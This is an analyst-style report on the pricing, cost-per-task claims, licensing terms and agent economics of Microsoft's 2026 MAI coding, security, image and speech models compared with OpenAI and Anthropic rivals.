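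### From the security test to a customer's bill

Customers can't buy MAI Cyber 2 Flash by the token, because Microsoft offers it only inside its own security products. TrustList points out that Microsoft's figures are the cost of an offline evaluation, not what a customer pays. A customer's saving depends on how Microsoft charges for the security products.

From mid-December, the model will replace the one that eligible customers now use in the MAI profile of MDASH, Microsoft's system for scanning code. The old model is probably MAI Cyber 1.1 Flash, which is also small. These customers would move from one cheap model to another, so the comparison with Astra is a poor guide to how their costs will change.

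The first security model shows how a large saving on single tasks can shrink across a whole system. Quartz (2026) reports Microsoft's claim that MDASH, using MAI-Cyber-1-Flash with OpenAI's GPT-5.4, scored 96% on the CyberGym benchmark at half the cost of its existing configuration. According to Microsoft AI's *Introducing MAI-Cyber-1-Flash inside MDASH*, the small model could handle up to 90% of all tasks.

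If every task had cost the same and the small model had been almost free, moving 90% of the tasks to it would have cut the bill by nearly 90%. The smaller saving suggests that the remaining tasks were unusually expensive, or that the old configuration already used some cheap models. The total saving from MAI Cyber 2 Flash would also depend on how much of a customer's spending it replaced. If it cut the cost of tasks done by Astra by 98%, and those tasks made up half of the customer's spending, the total bill would fall by 49%.

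### Is Astra worth more than its score?

Astra can do much more than CyberGymE2E measures. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes Astra as a general model for software, science and professional work as well as security. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that Astra, with its safeguards off, compromised a well-protected simulated network in every completed run. Scores above 90% on CyberGymE2E leave little room to show such differences. But a customer who only wants to scan code may not need the extra ability or have a reason to pay for it.

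The cost of a missed vulnerability matters more. Suppose Astra's true pass rate is one percentage point higher than MAI Cyber 2 Flash's, which is possible given the margin of error. If we take the 40-step bills above and assume Microsoft's model uses twice as many tokens, Astra would be the better buy once a miss cost more than about $425. Many missed vulnerabilities in important software would cost far more than that.

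But a customer could run Microsoft's model more than 50 times for the price of one attempt with Astra. Repeated attempts help only when the model misses things by chance, rather than because the task is beyond it. They also produce more reports for someone to check. For large amounts of code, running the cheaper model several times and giving Astra the most important parts would probably work better than using either model alone.

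### The claim of 89% savings on images and speech

In September, AI Founders' *Microsoft's In-House AI Models Cut Costs Up to 89% Versus OpenAI* (2026) covered two new models, MAI-Image-2.5-Pro for images and MAI-Voice-2-Flash for speech. AI Founders said teams using OpenAI's image or speech models on Azure could switch to something "89% cheaper" under the same contract.

Microsoft's own claim is much narrower and concerns only the speech model. In *Introducing MAI-Image-2.5-Pro and MAI-Voice-2-Flash* (23 July 2026), Microsoft AI says that MAI-Voice-2-Flash reduced GPU costs by up to 89% in Dynamics 365 Contact Center, Microsoft's call-centre software. It names no OpenAI model in that comparison.

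The comparison is probably with the model the call-centre software used before. It is unlikely to be with MAI-Voice-2, Microsoft's larger speech model, because Flash is only twice as fast as that model and 32% cheaper. The earlier model may have come from OpenAI, but that is a guess.

For images, Microsoft says that MAI-Image-2.5 cut GPU costs in PowerPoint by up to 84% compared with OpenAI's GPT-Image-2. That figure is for the standard model. AI Founders' report refers to the Pro version, for which Microsoft claims no saving. AI Founders therefore seems to have combined a speech figure with the OpenAI comparison for the standard image model.

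Both percentages are also upper limits. Microsoft reports that MAI-Image-2.5 was 2.5 times as efficient under medium load as the earlier model in OneDrive, its file-storage service. If that means 2.5 times as many images from the same hardware, the saving is 60%. Microsoft doesn't name the earlier model, so this figure isn't directly comparable with the 84%, but it may be closer to an ordinary result.

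Customers also can't tell from a fall in GPU costs how much less they will pay. If GPUs made up 60% of the price of a speech service, an 89% cut in GPU costs would lower the price by 53% if Microsoft passed on the whole saving, and by nothing if it kept the price the same. People who pay a flat fee for PowerPoint pay the same when Microsoft switches to a cheaper image model.

The published prices can't confirm the savings either:

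- MAI-Voice-2-Flash costs $15 per million characters. At roughly 900 characters a minute, a minute of speech costs about 1.4 cents. The 32% price cut implies that MAI-Voice-2 costs about $22 per million characters, or 2 cents a minute.
- MAI-Image-2.5-Pro costs $106 per million image output tokens. An image that took 1,000 output tokens would cost about 11 cents, and one that took 4,000 would cost about 42 cents, before any charge for input. To compare the price of an image with OpenAI's, a customer needs the number of tokens each model uses for the same picture, as well as both token prices.

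### MAI Image 2.7

Microsoft AI's launch post puts MAI Image 2.7 first in a ranking, probably one run by Arena, a site where people vote between the outputs of different models. Microsoft had promoted an earlier model's second place for image editing on Arena in a headline linked from Microsoft AI's *Introducing MAI Image 2.5 Pro and MAI Voice 2 Flash*.

If so, the first-place ranking is evidence that people like the model's pictures, but not that the pictures are cheap. The price per image is unconfirmed, so it can't be compared with OpenAI's.

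Figures for earlier models are a poor substitute for figures on MAI-Image-2.7. Microsoft (2026) made MAI-Image-2.6 and a Flash version generally available on 27 October, three weeks before it announced 2.7, so the 84% saving in PowerPoint comes from a model two versions older than 2.7. The newer model could need more computing to produce better pictures, or less if Microsoft has made it more efficient.

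### Realtime 1, Decision 1.1 and the seventh model

Neither a price nor a cost per task is confirmed for any of these three. Microsoft presumably shows customers a price for MAI Decision 1.1 in Foundry, where the model is already available.

A cost per task would be harder to define for some of these models than for the coding ones. The length of a conversation with MAI Realtime 1, for example, depends on the caller as well as the model. A price per minute would be easier to compare, but a model that talks too slowly could be expensive per call even if its price per minute is low. For a call centre, the closest equivalent to the cost per solved task would be the cost per resolved problem.

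The seventh model is probably MAI Transcribe 2. If so, cost per minute of audio would be a natural measure, together with error rate. In July, Microsoft promoted the earlier MAI-Transcribe-1.5 on accuracy and claimed no cost saving, reporting that error rates in Dragon Copilot, its product for medical staff, had halved for most of the languages tested.

MAI Decision 1.1 is the hardest to judge because its purpose is unclear. If it makes short, structured decisions, a cost per decision would make sense, but only alongside how often the decisions are right.

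### Does "cost per task" mean the same thing across the family?

Cost per task means roughly the same thing for the coding and security models, but Microsoft used promotional prices for the coding models, which customers can buy in Copilot, and list prices for the security model, which customers can't buy by the token. If Microsoft had applied the coding models' 50% discount to the security model, it could have advertised a cost of less than 1% of Astra's.

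The GPU savings are a different measure that compares what Microsoft spends on hardware, so an 89% saving on speech can't be ranked against a 95% saving on coding. The first security model's 50% saving is a third measure, which compares two versions of a whole system.

The choice of rival affects the claimed savings even more than the choice of measure does. MAI Code 2 Flash and MAI Cyber 2 Flash seem to have the same list price. At that price, the coding model costs about 30% more per task than GPT-6 Luna, while the security model costs at least 98% less than GPT-6 Astra.

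## On what terms can customers obtain and run the models?

For now, most customers can get the new coding models only through GitHub Copilot, where they pay by the token and can't change the model. Large companies can also ask about MAI Licensed Weights, a programme for tuning an MAI model and running it in the company's own part of Azure. Weights are a model's learned parameters, which tuning adjusts to change how the model behaves.

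"Flexible licensing" therefore covers everything from a $10 subscription to a negotiated contract. In this table, a question mark means a term is unpublished or unconfirmed.

| Route | Who can use it | What they pay for | Where the model runs | What they can change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub Copilot | Subscribers on eligible plans | Tokens, through AI credits | Microsoft's servers | Instructions and settings |
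| Microsoft Foundry | Azure customers, but probably only a limited preview for the coding models | Tokens or reserved capacity | Azure | Instructions, and weights if the model supports tuning |
| OpenRouter, Vercel, Hermes, OpenCode and Kilo (planned) | ? | ? | ? | ? |
| Frontier Tuning | Business customers | ? | The customer's own environment | Weights, through further training |
| MAI Licensed Weights | At first, clients of Microsoft's Frontier Company | ? | The customer's own Azure | Weights, through further training |
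| MAI-Code-1.1-Flash, downloaded | Apparently anyone with a large enough computer | Hardware and electricity | The customer's computer | ? |

### Copilot and Foundry

Copilot is the easiest way to use the models. GitHub offers both coding models in ten places, including Visual Studio Code, Apple's Xcode and the JetBrains programming tools, so most developers can keep their usual editor. Companies that have built their own agent software would usually prefer to call the models directly, which they can do through Foundry.

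*Microsoft rolls out new first-party models and updates to agentic AI* (Dotson, 2026) lists both coding models among Microsoft's additions to Foundry, but describes them as generally available on GitHub. The Foundry release is therefore probably a limited preview, and it is unclear who qualifies.

Decision 1.1 is generally available in Foundry. It is a separate Microsoft model built on Google's Gemma 4, not a member of the MAI family as listed earlier, so the seven MAI models probably include both MAI Transcribe 2 and MAI Work Flash. According to Dotson, Decision 1.1 is for quick choices inside software, such as where to route a request or how to classify it. It attaches a confidence score to each answer, so an application can avoid acting on answers with low scores. Google publishes the weights of its Gemma models, so a customer could tune the same base without Microsoft, but wouldn't get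 the benefit of Microsoft's training.

Foundry customers can pay by the token or reserve a fixed amount of processing capacity through provisioned throughput units (PTUs). Microsoft AI's *MAI-thinking-1 model card* describes pay-as-you-go use of the June reasoning model and also mentions PTUs. Microsoft may well sell MAI Code 2 both ways, but its Foundry prices are unconfirmed.

Companies can also use Foundry to train some models further on their own data, on computers run by Microsoft. Dotson says this works for "supported models", which may or may not include MAI Code 2.

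### Outlets outside Microsoft

TrustList reported plans to offer MAI Code 2 through two coding tools, OpenCode and Kilo. Plans for three other outlets are less certain: OpenRouter, a marketplace for many companies' models; Vercel, a web-hosting company; and Hermes, an open-source agent. None of the five has a confirmed date or price for the model.

A listing on OpenRouter would fit Microsoft's earlier plans. In June, Microsoft AI's *Building a hill-climbing machine* promised MAI models on OpenRouter and on two hosting companies, Fireworks and Baseten, and said developers would be able to tune the weights themselves. An OpenRouter listing would make it easier to test MAI Code 2 outside Copilot, but the model might still run on Azure, because a marketplace can pass requests on to Microsoft's servers.

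The arrangement with Baseten went further. Baseten said it would have access to the weights of MAI-Thinking-1, run the model itself and let customers tune it without sending their tuning data back to Microsoft. So Microsoft has been willing to trust an outside company with a model's weights, although one specialist host is easier to supervise than hundreds of customers.

### What Microsoft has said about Licensed Weights

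Microsoft AI says only that the programme "will initially be available through our Frontier Company engagements" and that interested customers should contact their Microsoft account team. Frontier Company is a Microsoft business that sends engineers to build AI systems with customers. THE Journal's *New Microsoft Initiative Aims to Help Move AI Projects* (2026) puts its budget at $2.5 billion and its staff at about 6,000, so the programme will probably start with large companies.

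The main restriction is that customers may run the licensed models only in Azure, according to a press report by Dobler (2026), *Microsoft lässt Kunden die Gewichte seiner KI-Modelle anpassen*. Another by Maldonado (2026), *MAI Licensed Weights, los modelos de Microsoft en tu Azure*, also describes a model that runs in the customer's Azure, and adds that Microsoft doesn't publish the weights. A customer unhappy with Azure's prices therefore can't move the model to Amazon's cloud or to its own data centre.

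These terms are much more restrictive than open weights, which anyone can download. Microsoft had publicly supported open weights in a letter it signed with Meta, Nvidia and more than 20 others. The Decoder's *Microsoft's open-weight AI push is so obviously an Azure play it hurts* describes the letter as a way to sell Azure. Licensed Weights fits that interpretation well, since every customer of the programme also becomes a customer for Azure's chips.

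Several terms that a buyer would need are unpublished:

- **Eligible models.** Customers have tuned MAI Code 2 Flash, so it is a likely candidate. MAI Code 2 is less certain.
- **The price and its basis.** Microsoft could charge a flat fee, a fee per chip or a fee per token. A fee per token would remove much of the reason to hold the weights.
- **Access to the weights.** The customer might receive files it can inspect, or only the right to run a sealed copy.
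- **The end of the contract.** It is unclear whether a customer could keep using its tuned model after the licence ends or Microsoft retires the original.

The last term could be expensive for companies that tune a model. Microsoft replaced its June coding model after two months, and a company that spends half a year on tuning will want to use the model for longer than two months.

### Tuning without a licence

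Microsoft offered custom models before it announced Licensed Weights. Its Frontier Tuning service, introduced in June, trains MAI models on a customer's own workflows by reinforcement learning. Microsoft (2026) says this happens inside the customer's "compliance boundary", the part of its systems where its own data rules apply. Microsoft AI says the customer's institutional knowledge becomes part of the model and "stays yours", but this promise about knowledge doesn't clearly give the customer a right to take the tuned model elsewhere.

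Four customers report good results, all on a page that Microsoft uses to sell tuning:

- AT&T is the 5G operator, quoted earlier, whose version of MAI Code 2 Flash was 50 times cheaper than GPT-6.1 Sol.
- Optimizely, which sells software for testing websites, raised a Microsoft model's score on its task from 66.1 to 83.6. The tuned model beat Sol at about a fifteenth of the cost per successful result.
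- Woven by Toyota tuned Flash to repair violations of MISRA, a coding standard for car software. It produced usable repairs in 44% of the cases where larger models' repairs had needed human rework, at less than a tenth of the cost.
- Alaska Airlines reached 91% accuracy in classifying aircraft reports and also beat Sol.

Optimizely's result is the most informative because it includes a score from before tuning. If Optimizely used Flash, its cost ratio is close to the one in Microsoft's benchmark test, where standard, untuned Flash costs about a fourteenth as much as Sol per solved task. Tuning would then have improved quality and left the saving about the same.

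The Toyota figure covers only cases where the larger models did badly, so it leaves out any cases where they succeeded and the tuned model would have failed. A tuned model that was no better overall than the larger models could still have fixed many of the cases where they did badly.

All of these customers seem to have compared a tuned Microsoft model with rivals' standard models. That is the right comparison for someone choosing between those two options, but it can't show that Microsoft's model is a better base for tuning than an open-weight model, which a customer could tune and then run anywhere.

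Maldonado presents AT&T as an example of Licensed Weights, but Microsoft AI doesn't say that AT&T held a licence. The programme "will" become available, so AT&T's result may have come from ordinary tuning.

### Running the August model locally

MAI-Code-1.1-Flash is the only recent MAI coding model with a confirmed version that customers can run on their own computers. Microsoft AI shrank the model by storing each of its 138 billion parameters in 3 bits, so they take up about 52 gigabytes, compared with 276 at the more usual 16 bits. The recommended 120 gigabytes of memory leaves room for the context, which can be up to 256,000 tokens long. Microsoft AI says the compressed model performs about as well as the full one on two coding benchmarks.

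A local copy can work without sending code to Microsoft, which Licensed Weights can't offer if the model has to stay in Azure. Running the model locally is unlikely to save much money, though. In the earlier examples, the session with rereading costs about 3.3 cents at the August model's hosted price. A $4,000 computer costs as much as about 120,000 such sessions, before electricity.

Microsoft AI planned to offer experimental access to the local version in Copilot, whose router could then send suitable work to the customer's machine. That access may be brief, because a notice in GitHub's *Secret scanning on demand for developers and agents* confirms the model's retirement from Copilot on 18 December. A downloaded copy should keep working in other software if the licence allows it, but the terms for commercial use, modification and resale are unconfirmed.

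### What OpenAI and Anthropic offer

Inside Copilot, the rivals' terms are much the same as Microsoft's, but the MAI models are normally on by default for business customers, while GitHub leaves Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 off until an administrator turns it on (GitHub, 2026). Fable 5.2 also requires data retention by default, which some companies won't accept. Opus 5.5 may have different rules.

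Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to license the weights of the models in Microsoft's comparison. OpenAI did publish the weights of two smaller gpt-oss models in 2025, which customers can tune and run on any suitable hardware. Both models are much older than GPT-6.1 Sol and are no substitute for it on difficult work.

OpenAI and Anthropic can offer their models on more clouds than Microsoft's licence allows. Anthropic sells Claude through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds, and OpenAI has been free to use any cloud provider since April 2026. A company whose data is already in Amazon's cloud can use Claude there without holding any weights, but it can't run a licensed MAI model there.

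Tuning isn't unique to Microsoft's models either, since Microsoft has offered reinforcement fine-tuning of o4-mini, an older OpenAI reasoning model, on Azure. Whether customers can tune the GPT-6 models or Opus 5.5 is unconfirmed. Frontier Company's clients can choose OpenAI, Anthropic or open-source models instead of MAI models, according to Fortune (2026).

### When is a fixed bill cheaper?

A customer that runs a licensed model on its own capacity pays for that capacity whether or not it is busy. Unless the licence fee depends on use, the cost per task becomes:

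cost per task = monthly cost of hardware, licence and upkeep ÷ tasks run that month

This example is illustrative, and none of its assumptions come from Microsoft. A company rents eight chips in Azure to run MAI Code 2, at $3 per chip per hour. The chips cost about $17,500 over a 730-hour month. The licence, tuning and upkeep cost another $12,500, for a total of about $30,000. The chips can complete at most 200 tasks an hour, or 146,000 a month.

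| Share of capacity used | Tasks per month | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 146,000 | $0.21 |
| 67% | about 98,000 | $0.31 |
| 50% | 73,000 | $0.41 |
| 33% | about 48,000 | $0.62 |
| 10% | 14,600 | $2.05 |

MAI Code 2 costs $0.309 per task at Copilot's promotional price and would cost $0.618 at list price. To save money, the company therefore has to use about two-thirds of its capacity during the promotion and about a third afterwards. It breaks even at 27% compared with GPT-6.1 Sol and at about 3% compared with Opus 5.5.

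A team that keeps the chips completely busy for 40 hours a week uses only 24% of the month's capacity, less than a third. Its tasks cost about $0.86 each, more than with Sol. A backup server whose chips sat idle would also raise the cost per task, from $0.41 to $0.65 at 73,000 tasks a month.

Microsoft can probably keep its chips in use more of the time than a single company could, because it shares them among many customers who are busy at different times. It could therefore charge less per token than most companies would pay to run the same model themselves. A customer that reserves capacity in Foundry risks paying for idle time, just as it would if it ran the model itself, but it doesn't need a licence for the weights.

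The case for Licensed Weights is stronger when tuning lets a small model replace an expensive one, as at AT&T, but fixed costs can still greatly reduce the saving. Suppose Sol costs $0.76 per task, computing for the tuned model costs a fiftieth of that, about 1.5 cents, and the licence, tuning and upkeep again cost $12,500 a month. At 100,000 tasks a month, these fixed costs add 12.5 cents per task, so the tuned model is only about five times cheaper than Sol. At a million tasks a month, it is about 27 times cheaper.

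## Do always-on agents make price-performance decisive?

Price matters most to a company with thousands of short tasks a day and a cheap way to check the results. It matters much less if people review every result. Microsoft hasn't yet tuned its coding models for very long tasks, so its argument is weakest there.

### The argument in steps

In its launch post, Microsoft AI observes that "token spend skyrockets" and says customers want "a price point that lets you run agents 24-7". It leaves out most of the reasoning in between, which probably goes like this:

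1. A person asks a model for help now and then during a working day. An agent can work all 168 hours of the week, about four times as many as an office worker, and one person can run several agents at once.
2. At each step the agent rereads its context and adds to it, so a task with twice as many steps costs more than twice as much. For the 20-step and 40-step agents in the earlier examples, the cost with MAI Code 2 rises about 2.8 times, if cached input costs a tenth of regular input.
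3. A company's bill therefore grows faster than its number of users.
4. Once the bill is large, a slightly weaker but much cheaper model gets more work done for the same money.

Satya Nadella has made a broader version of the argument. In his October letter to shareholders, quoted in Microsoft's (2026) guide to controlling AI costs, he wrote that "customers will increasingly measure the cost of tokens against the outcomes they produce". Estrada (2026) reports in *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella's AI question for every business* that he followed it with an essay on how much intelligence a task is worth. His version doesn't always favour the cheap model, since some outcomes are worth the price of an expensive one.

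The second step applies only within a task. An agent that does 1,000 short tasks a day can start each one with a nearly empty context, so its bill grows in proportion to the number of tasks. The bill grows faster than that only if the tasks get longer. "Always on" could mean many short tasks or a few very long ones, and Microsoft has better evidence for its models on short tasks.

### A month of agent work

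Suppose a company gives its agents 1,000 coding tasks a day for 30 days. With the task costs and pass rates from Microsoft's own test, the month looks like this:

| Model | Monthly bill | Tasks solved | Tasks failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAI Code 2, promotional price | $9,270 | 18,960 | 11,040 |
| MAI Code 2, list price | $18,540 | 18,960 | 11,040 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | $22,830 | 19,230 | 10,770 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $189,180 | 19,590 | 10,410 |

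At MAI Code 2's promotional price, Opus costs about $180,000 a month more and solves 630 more tasks. Few companies would pay that without asking what the extra tasks are worth. Sol costs about $13,600 a month more than MAI Code 2 and solves 270 more tasks, and the cost difference falls to about $4,300 once the promotion ends. High volume is therefore a strong reason to leave Opus but a much weaker reason to choose Microsoft over OpenAI.

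Microsoft's case is strongest when the budget is fixed. For $9,270, a company could solve about 19,000 tasks with MAI Code 2, 7,800 with Sol or 960 with Opus. But the company benefits from MAI Code 2's extra capacity only if it has 30,000 tasks worth doing.

### Is AI spending really growing this fast?

GitHub's switch to token billing in June fits the argument, since flat fees no longer covered the cost of agent sessions that ran for hours. In August, GitHub (2026) announced that it would reopen sign-ups to new business customers who pay by credit card or PayPal, but with stricter account checks and advance payment for each seat. It gave availability and reliability as the reasons for these requirements, so demand still seemed to be straining the service.

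A bill can rise without any new users. According to the same notice, the default effort level for Copilot code reviews was due to change from Lite to Balanced on 28 September. If those are the lowest and middle levels in GitHub's cost estimates, the average cost of a review rose from $0.25 to $1.50 for customers who kept the default.

Some large companies have already reached their limits on AI spending. By early June, Uber had capped employees' AI spending after using up its budget in four months. Salesforce was spending $300 million on Anthropic's models and had stopped hiring engineers. Microsoft cancelled Claude Code licences in the division that makes Windows and Office after engineers' use exceeded the budget, and moved the developers to GitHub Copilot CLI.

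Part of the growth is waste. In June, Nadella told Microsoft's staff to stop wasting tokens and admitted to "tokenmaxxing" himself, which is slang for using as many tokens as possible (Okemwa, 2026, *Microsoft CEO admits AI tokenmaxxing is "addictive"*). A company can cut this spending without changing models.

The most detailed evidence comes from OpenAI. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) puts the median researcher's AI use at $2,400 a day at list prices. The heaviest users reach $23,000 a day (Udinmwen, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, 2026). Emberson calculates for Epoch AI, in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, that the value of researchers' coding-agent use, at the prices outside developers pay, has recently doubled about every month.

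These agents also come close to running around the clock. Popular AI (2026), in *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day*, explains that OpenAI counts eight hours of running time as one agent workday. That makes about 25 agent-hours for each day a researcher works, or roughly one agent running continuously. Popular AI notes that running time doesn't measure productivity or discoveries.

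*Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella Just Revealed 50 Million AI Agents* (Duprey, 2026) reports an even larger total for Microsoft itself. But an agent that answers two questions a week counts the same as one that writes code all night, so the total is poor evidence of how much agents cost to run.

### What $2,400 a day says about willingness to pay

Earlier examples assume an engineer is paid $100 an hour, which makes $2,400 three days' pay. So OpenAI's median researcher uses AI with a list price well above what the researcher's own time probably costs.

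The figure is weak evidence of what an ordinary company would pay, though, because OpenAI doesn't pay list prices for its own models. If it has spare chips, a researcher's tokens cost it only what it spends running those chips. If its chips are fully booked, every token a researcher uses is one it can't sell, so the true cost could be close to the list price. Researchers also don't pay the bill, and their work is unusually valuable to their employer.

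It does suggest that an organisation will use a great deal of AI when the work is valuable enough, but this doesn't clearly favour the cheapest model. At Microsoft's test costs, $2,400 buys about 380 tasks with Opus 5.5 or 7,800 with MAI Code 2. Hardly any researcher has 7,800 well-defined tasks a day, so someone with that budget may prefer fewer, better answers.

Fast growth in use also limits what a single price cut can do. If a company's use doubled every month, switching from Opus to MAI Code 2 would keep its bill below the old level for a little over four months, and switching from Sol would do so for less than six weeks. A company whose use grows more slowly would keep the savings for longer, but it would still need some control over how much its agents do.

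### Do errors outweigh the saving on long tasks?

Errors add up over a long task, as noted earlier. Suppose one model gets 99.9% of its steps right, a cheaper one gets 99.8% right, and neither can recover from a mistake:

| Steps in the task | Better model finishes | Cheaper model finishes |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 96% | 92% |
| 400 | 67% | 45% |
| 2,000 | 14% | 2% |

Real agents notice and fix many of their mistakes, so these figures are too pessimistic. The pattern is still a problem for Microsoft, whose claim of near-equal quality comes from benchmarks with tasks of limited length.

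Even at 2,000 steps, the cheaper model can cost less per finished task. If it costs a twentieth as much per attempt, it costs a little over a third as much per finished task. But it would need about 55 attempts for each success, and someone would have to recognise the one that worked.

Udinmwen reports that OpenAI's own agents complete 46% of research jobs that take a person several hours and fail 75% of complex coding tasks in the software that serves models. When agents fail this often, many customers would gain more from a better model than from a cheaper one.

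TrustList reports that Microsoft concedes a limit on very long agent work, which seems to conflict with a launch post about agents that run "24-7" and do "real engineering work". The two statements are compatible if Microsoft means a steady queue of everyday tasks. A company that starts a new session for each bug is using the models much as Microsoft recommends, but one that leaves an agent alone for a week to rewrite a large program probably isn't.

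### Who checks all this work?

Reviewing the agents' work can easily cost more than the tokens. If a $100-an-hour engineer spends five minutes on each of the 30,000 tasks in the monthly example, the reviews take 2,500 hours and cost $250,000. That is a full-time job for about 16 people. This table adds the cost of review to the token bill, with MAI Code 2 at its promotional price:

| Review time per task | Total cost with MAI Code 2 | Saving against Sol | Saving against Opus 5.5 |
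|---|---|---|---|
| None | $9,270 | 59% | 95% |
| 1 minute | $59,270 | 19% | 75% |
| 5 minutes | $259,270 | 5% | 41% |
| 15 minutes | $759,270 | 2% | 19% |

The saving in dollars is the same in every row. But with five minutes of review per task, the choice between MAI Code 2 and Sol changes the total cost by only 5%, and a model whose work was slightly quicker to check could easily make up the difference. If each failure takes another half-hour to fix, MAI Code 2 and Sol cost almost exactly the same.

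Agents can do some of the reviewing. At GitHub's average of $1.50 for a middle-level Copilot review, checking all 30,000 tasks would cost $45,000, nearly five times as much as writing the code with MAI Code 2. Even the lowest level of review would cost $7,500. A company that buys a cheap model to write code could therefore spend most of its AI budget on reviews.

Microsoft largely accepts this objection. Its cost guide warns that "a cheap answer that an analyst has to redo isn't cheap" and recommends measuring the cost of each case resolved to a standard the analysts trust. That is a better measure than the cost per task in its advertisements. For coding, that measure would include the time of everyone who reads, tests and repairs the result.

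### Falling token prices

If token prices keep falling, the bill may never get large enough to make price-performance decisive. Microsoft hasn't addressed this directly, but its remark about rising token spend implies that use is growing faster than prices are falling, which OpenAI's recent growth makes believable. If prices halve while use triples, for example, the bill still rises by half.

Still, growing bills don't ensure that Microsoft stays the cheapest. A company with a large bill has good reason to compare prices often, and at list price, MAI Code 2 would lose its lead over Sol if Sol's price fell by about a fifth.

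### Sending only the hard tasks to expensive models

A company can split its work between models. Suppose it can tell in advance which tenth of its tasks are hard, and sends those to Opus 5.5 and the rest to MAI Code 2. At Microsoft's average task costs, it would pay about $27,300 a month, 86% less than with Opus alone. The tasks sent to Opus would account for 69% of that bill.

If Sol were the everyday model instead, the bill would be about $39,500. MAI Code 2 would save 31% compared with Sol, rather than 59%, because both bills include the same spending on Opus. Halving the tasks that go to Opus would save slightly more than that. Once a company routes its tasks, deciding which ones are hard can matter as much as the price of the everyday model.

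Microsoft sells a product for this. Microsoft's *Model router in Foundry Models* (2026) explains that a single agent task can call a model dozens of times, and that many of the calls are routine, such as choosing the next tool or summarising its result. The router handles each call in two steps:

1. It removes the models that can't do what the request needs, such as reading an image or using a certain tool.
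2. It reads the request and the conversation so far, estimates how well each remaining model would answer, and picks one according to the customer's preference for quality, low cost or a balance.

The router can choose among more than 40 models from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek and Microsoft. It works inside rival coding tools such as Claude Code and Codex. A new Auto option, still in preview, lets developers use the router without setup.

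Choosing a model for each call fits the advice in *AI cost optimization*, an August post on Microsoft's Azure blog in which Sweetman (2026) called the request the "atomic unit" of AI spending. But the calls in an agent's task aren't independent, because switching models loses the benefit of the cache.

At step 21, the 40-step agent from the earlier examples has 60,000 tokens of context in the cache, and a routine step with Opus 5.5 costs about 3.2 cents, excluding cache writes. If the router switched to the cheaper MAI Code 2 for that one step, the new model would have to read the whole context at the uncached input price. The step would then cost about 3.3 cents at the promotional price, so switching would save nothing.

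The same step would cost about a third of a cent with MAI Code 2 Flash at its reported token price. So a short switch in the middle of a task saves money only if the second model is very cheap. A longer switch can also save money with MAI Code 2, since the model builds up its own cache after the first step. Microsoft's session affinity feature, which is in preview, keeps a conversation on its current model while the cache is probably still usable and the model's quality is comparable.

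The router suits customers with mixed work, but it weakens the case for MAI Code 2 because it can send routine calls to GPT-6 Luna or a DeepSeek model if either is in its pool. Microsoft earns something whichever model the router picks, as long as the request goes through Foundry.

### Microsoft's cost controls

Before Ignite, The Information's *Microsoft to Debut Products Aimed at Reducing Customers’ AI Costs* reported plans for a new Azure system to lower customers' AI bills, as part of an effort to hold off Anthropic and other competitors. Brady (2026), in *What's new in Microsoft Foundry*, describes several tools that match this:

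- **Cost controls**, in public preview, let customers set limits on spending.
- **Fleet**, also in public preview, shows how much each agent and model runs, how many tokens it uses and what it costs.
- **Agent Optimizer** has new preview features that search for a cheaper configuration of an agent that still meets the customer's standard of quality. It never changes an agent in use without approval.

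These tools address complaints that Microsoft says it hears from customers "again and again": teams can't tell which agent or software release raised the bill, they learn about the increase at the end of the month, and nothing stops a runaway agent before the invoice arrives.

Microsoft illustrates the problem with a fictional bank whose fraud-checking agent costs about 10 cents a case. After a change to a bigger model and a new prompt, each case costs about 40 cents, and the analysts notice no difference. The numbers come from a demonstration on synthetic data, so they aren't evidence of how often this happens. But the fourfold increase is larger than the gap between MAI Code 2 and Sol in Microsoft's coding test. A company that never checks how its agents are set up could lose more money than it saves by changing suppliers.

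A spending limit can also stop an always-on agent halfway through a task, in which case the company has paid for tokens without getting a usable result. A cheaper model makes this less likely, which is a modest point in Microsoft's favour.

### What have customers chosen so far?

There is little evidence yet that customers are choosing the new models because of their price. Microsoft doesn't appear to have published usage or sales figures for MAI Code 2 in the first weeks after launch. The programmers on Hacker News whom Aleinikov describes want an independent test first. The customers who praise MAI models on Microsoft's website had tuned them for narrow jobs, so their praise doesn't show what a typical buyer of MAI Code 2 would do.

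Microsoft says its customers' teams would switch to a cheaper model immediately if they knew the answers wouldn't get worse, which helps explain the caution. These teams need proof of quality, which a bigger discount wouldn't provide.

Some companies may also doubt that their agents are worth running at all, and a 95% saving won't change that if nobody uses the results. Duprey cites a warning from Gartner, a research firm, that companies will scrap many AI projects because their value is unclear.

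Microsoft seems to emphasize cost more than it used to when selling to these customers. In *Microsoft Ignite 2026 Keynote*, Giard (2026) writes that openness about what agents cost stood out most to him, and that many of the demonstrations showed token counts and prices. In *At Ignite, Microsoft Makes the Case for “Good Enough” Coding Models*, Smith (2026) sees the launch as a bet that development teams need affordable models for particular tasks more than the best model for every job.

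Many of Microsoft's customers won't choose between these models. Open Magazine's *Microsoft’s AI strategy* (2026) reports more than 30 million paid seats for Microsoft 365 Copilot. Microsoft gains from cheaper models wherever a seat has a flat fee, so the always-on argument may apply to Microsoft's own bills before it applies to those of most customers.

GitHub Copilot's default settings and automatic picker will make adoption hard to interpret. Use could rise because developers prefer the models, or only because Microsoft chose them on developers' behalf. Better evidence would be how often developers select MAI Code 2 themselves when Sol and Opus are also available, and whether they still do so after the price doubles in May.
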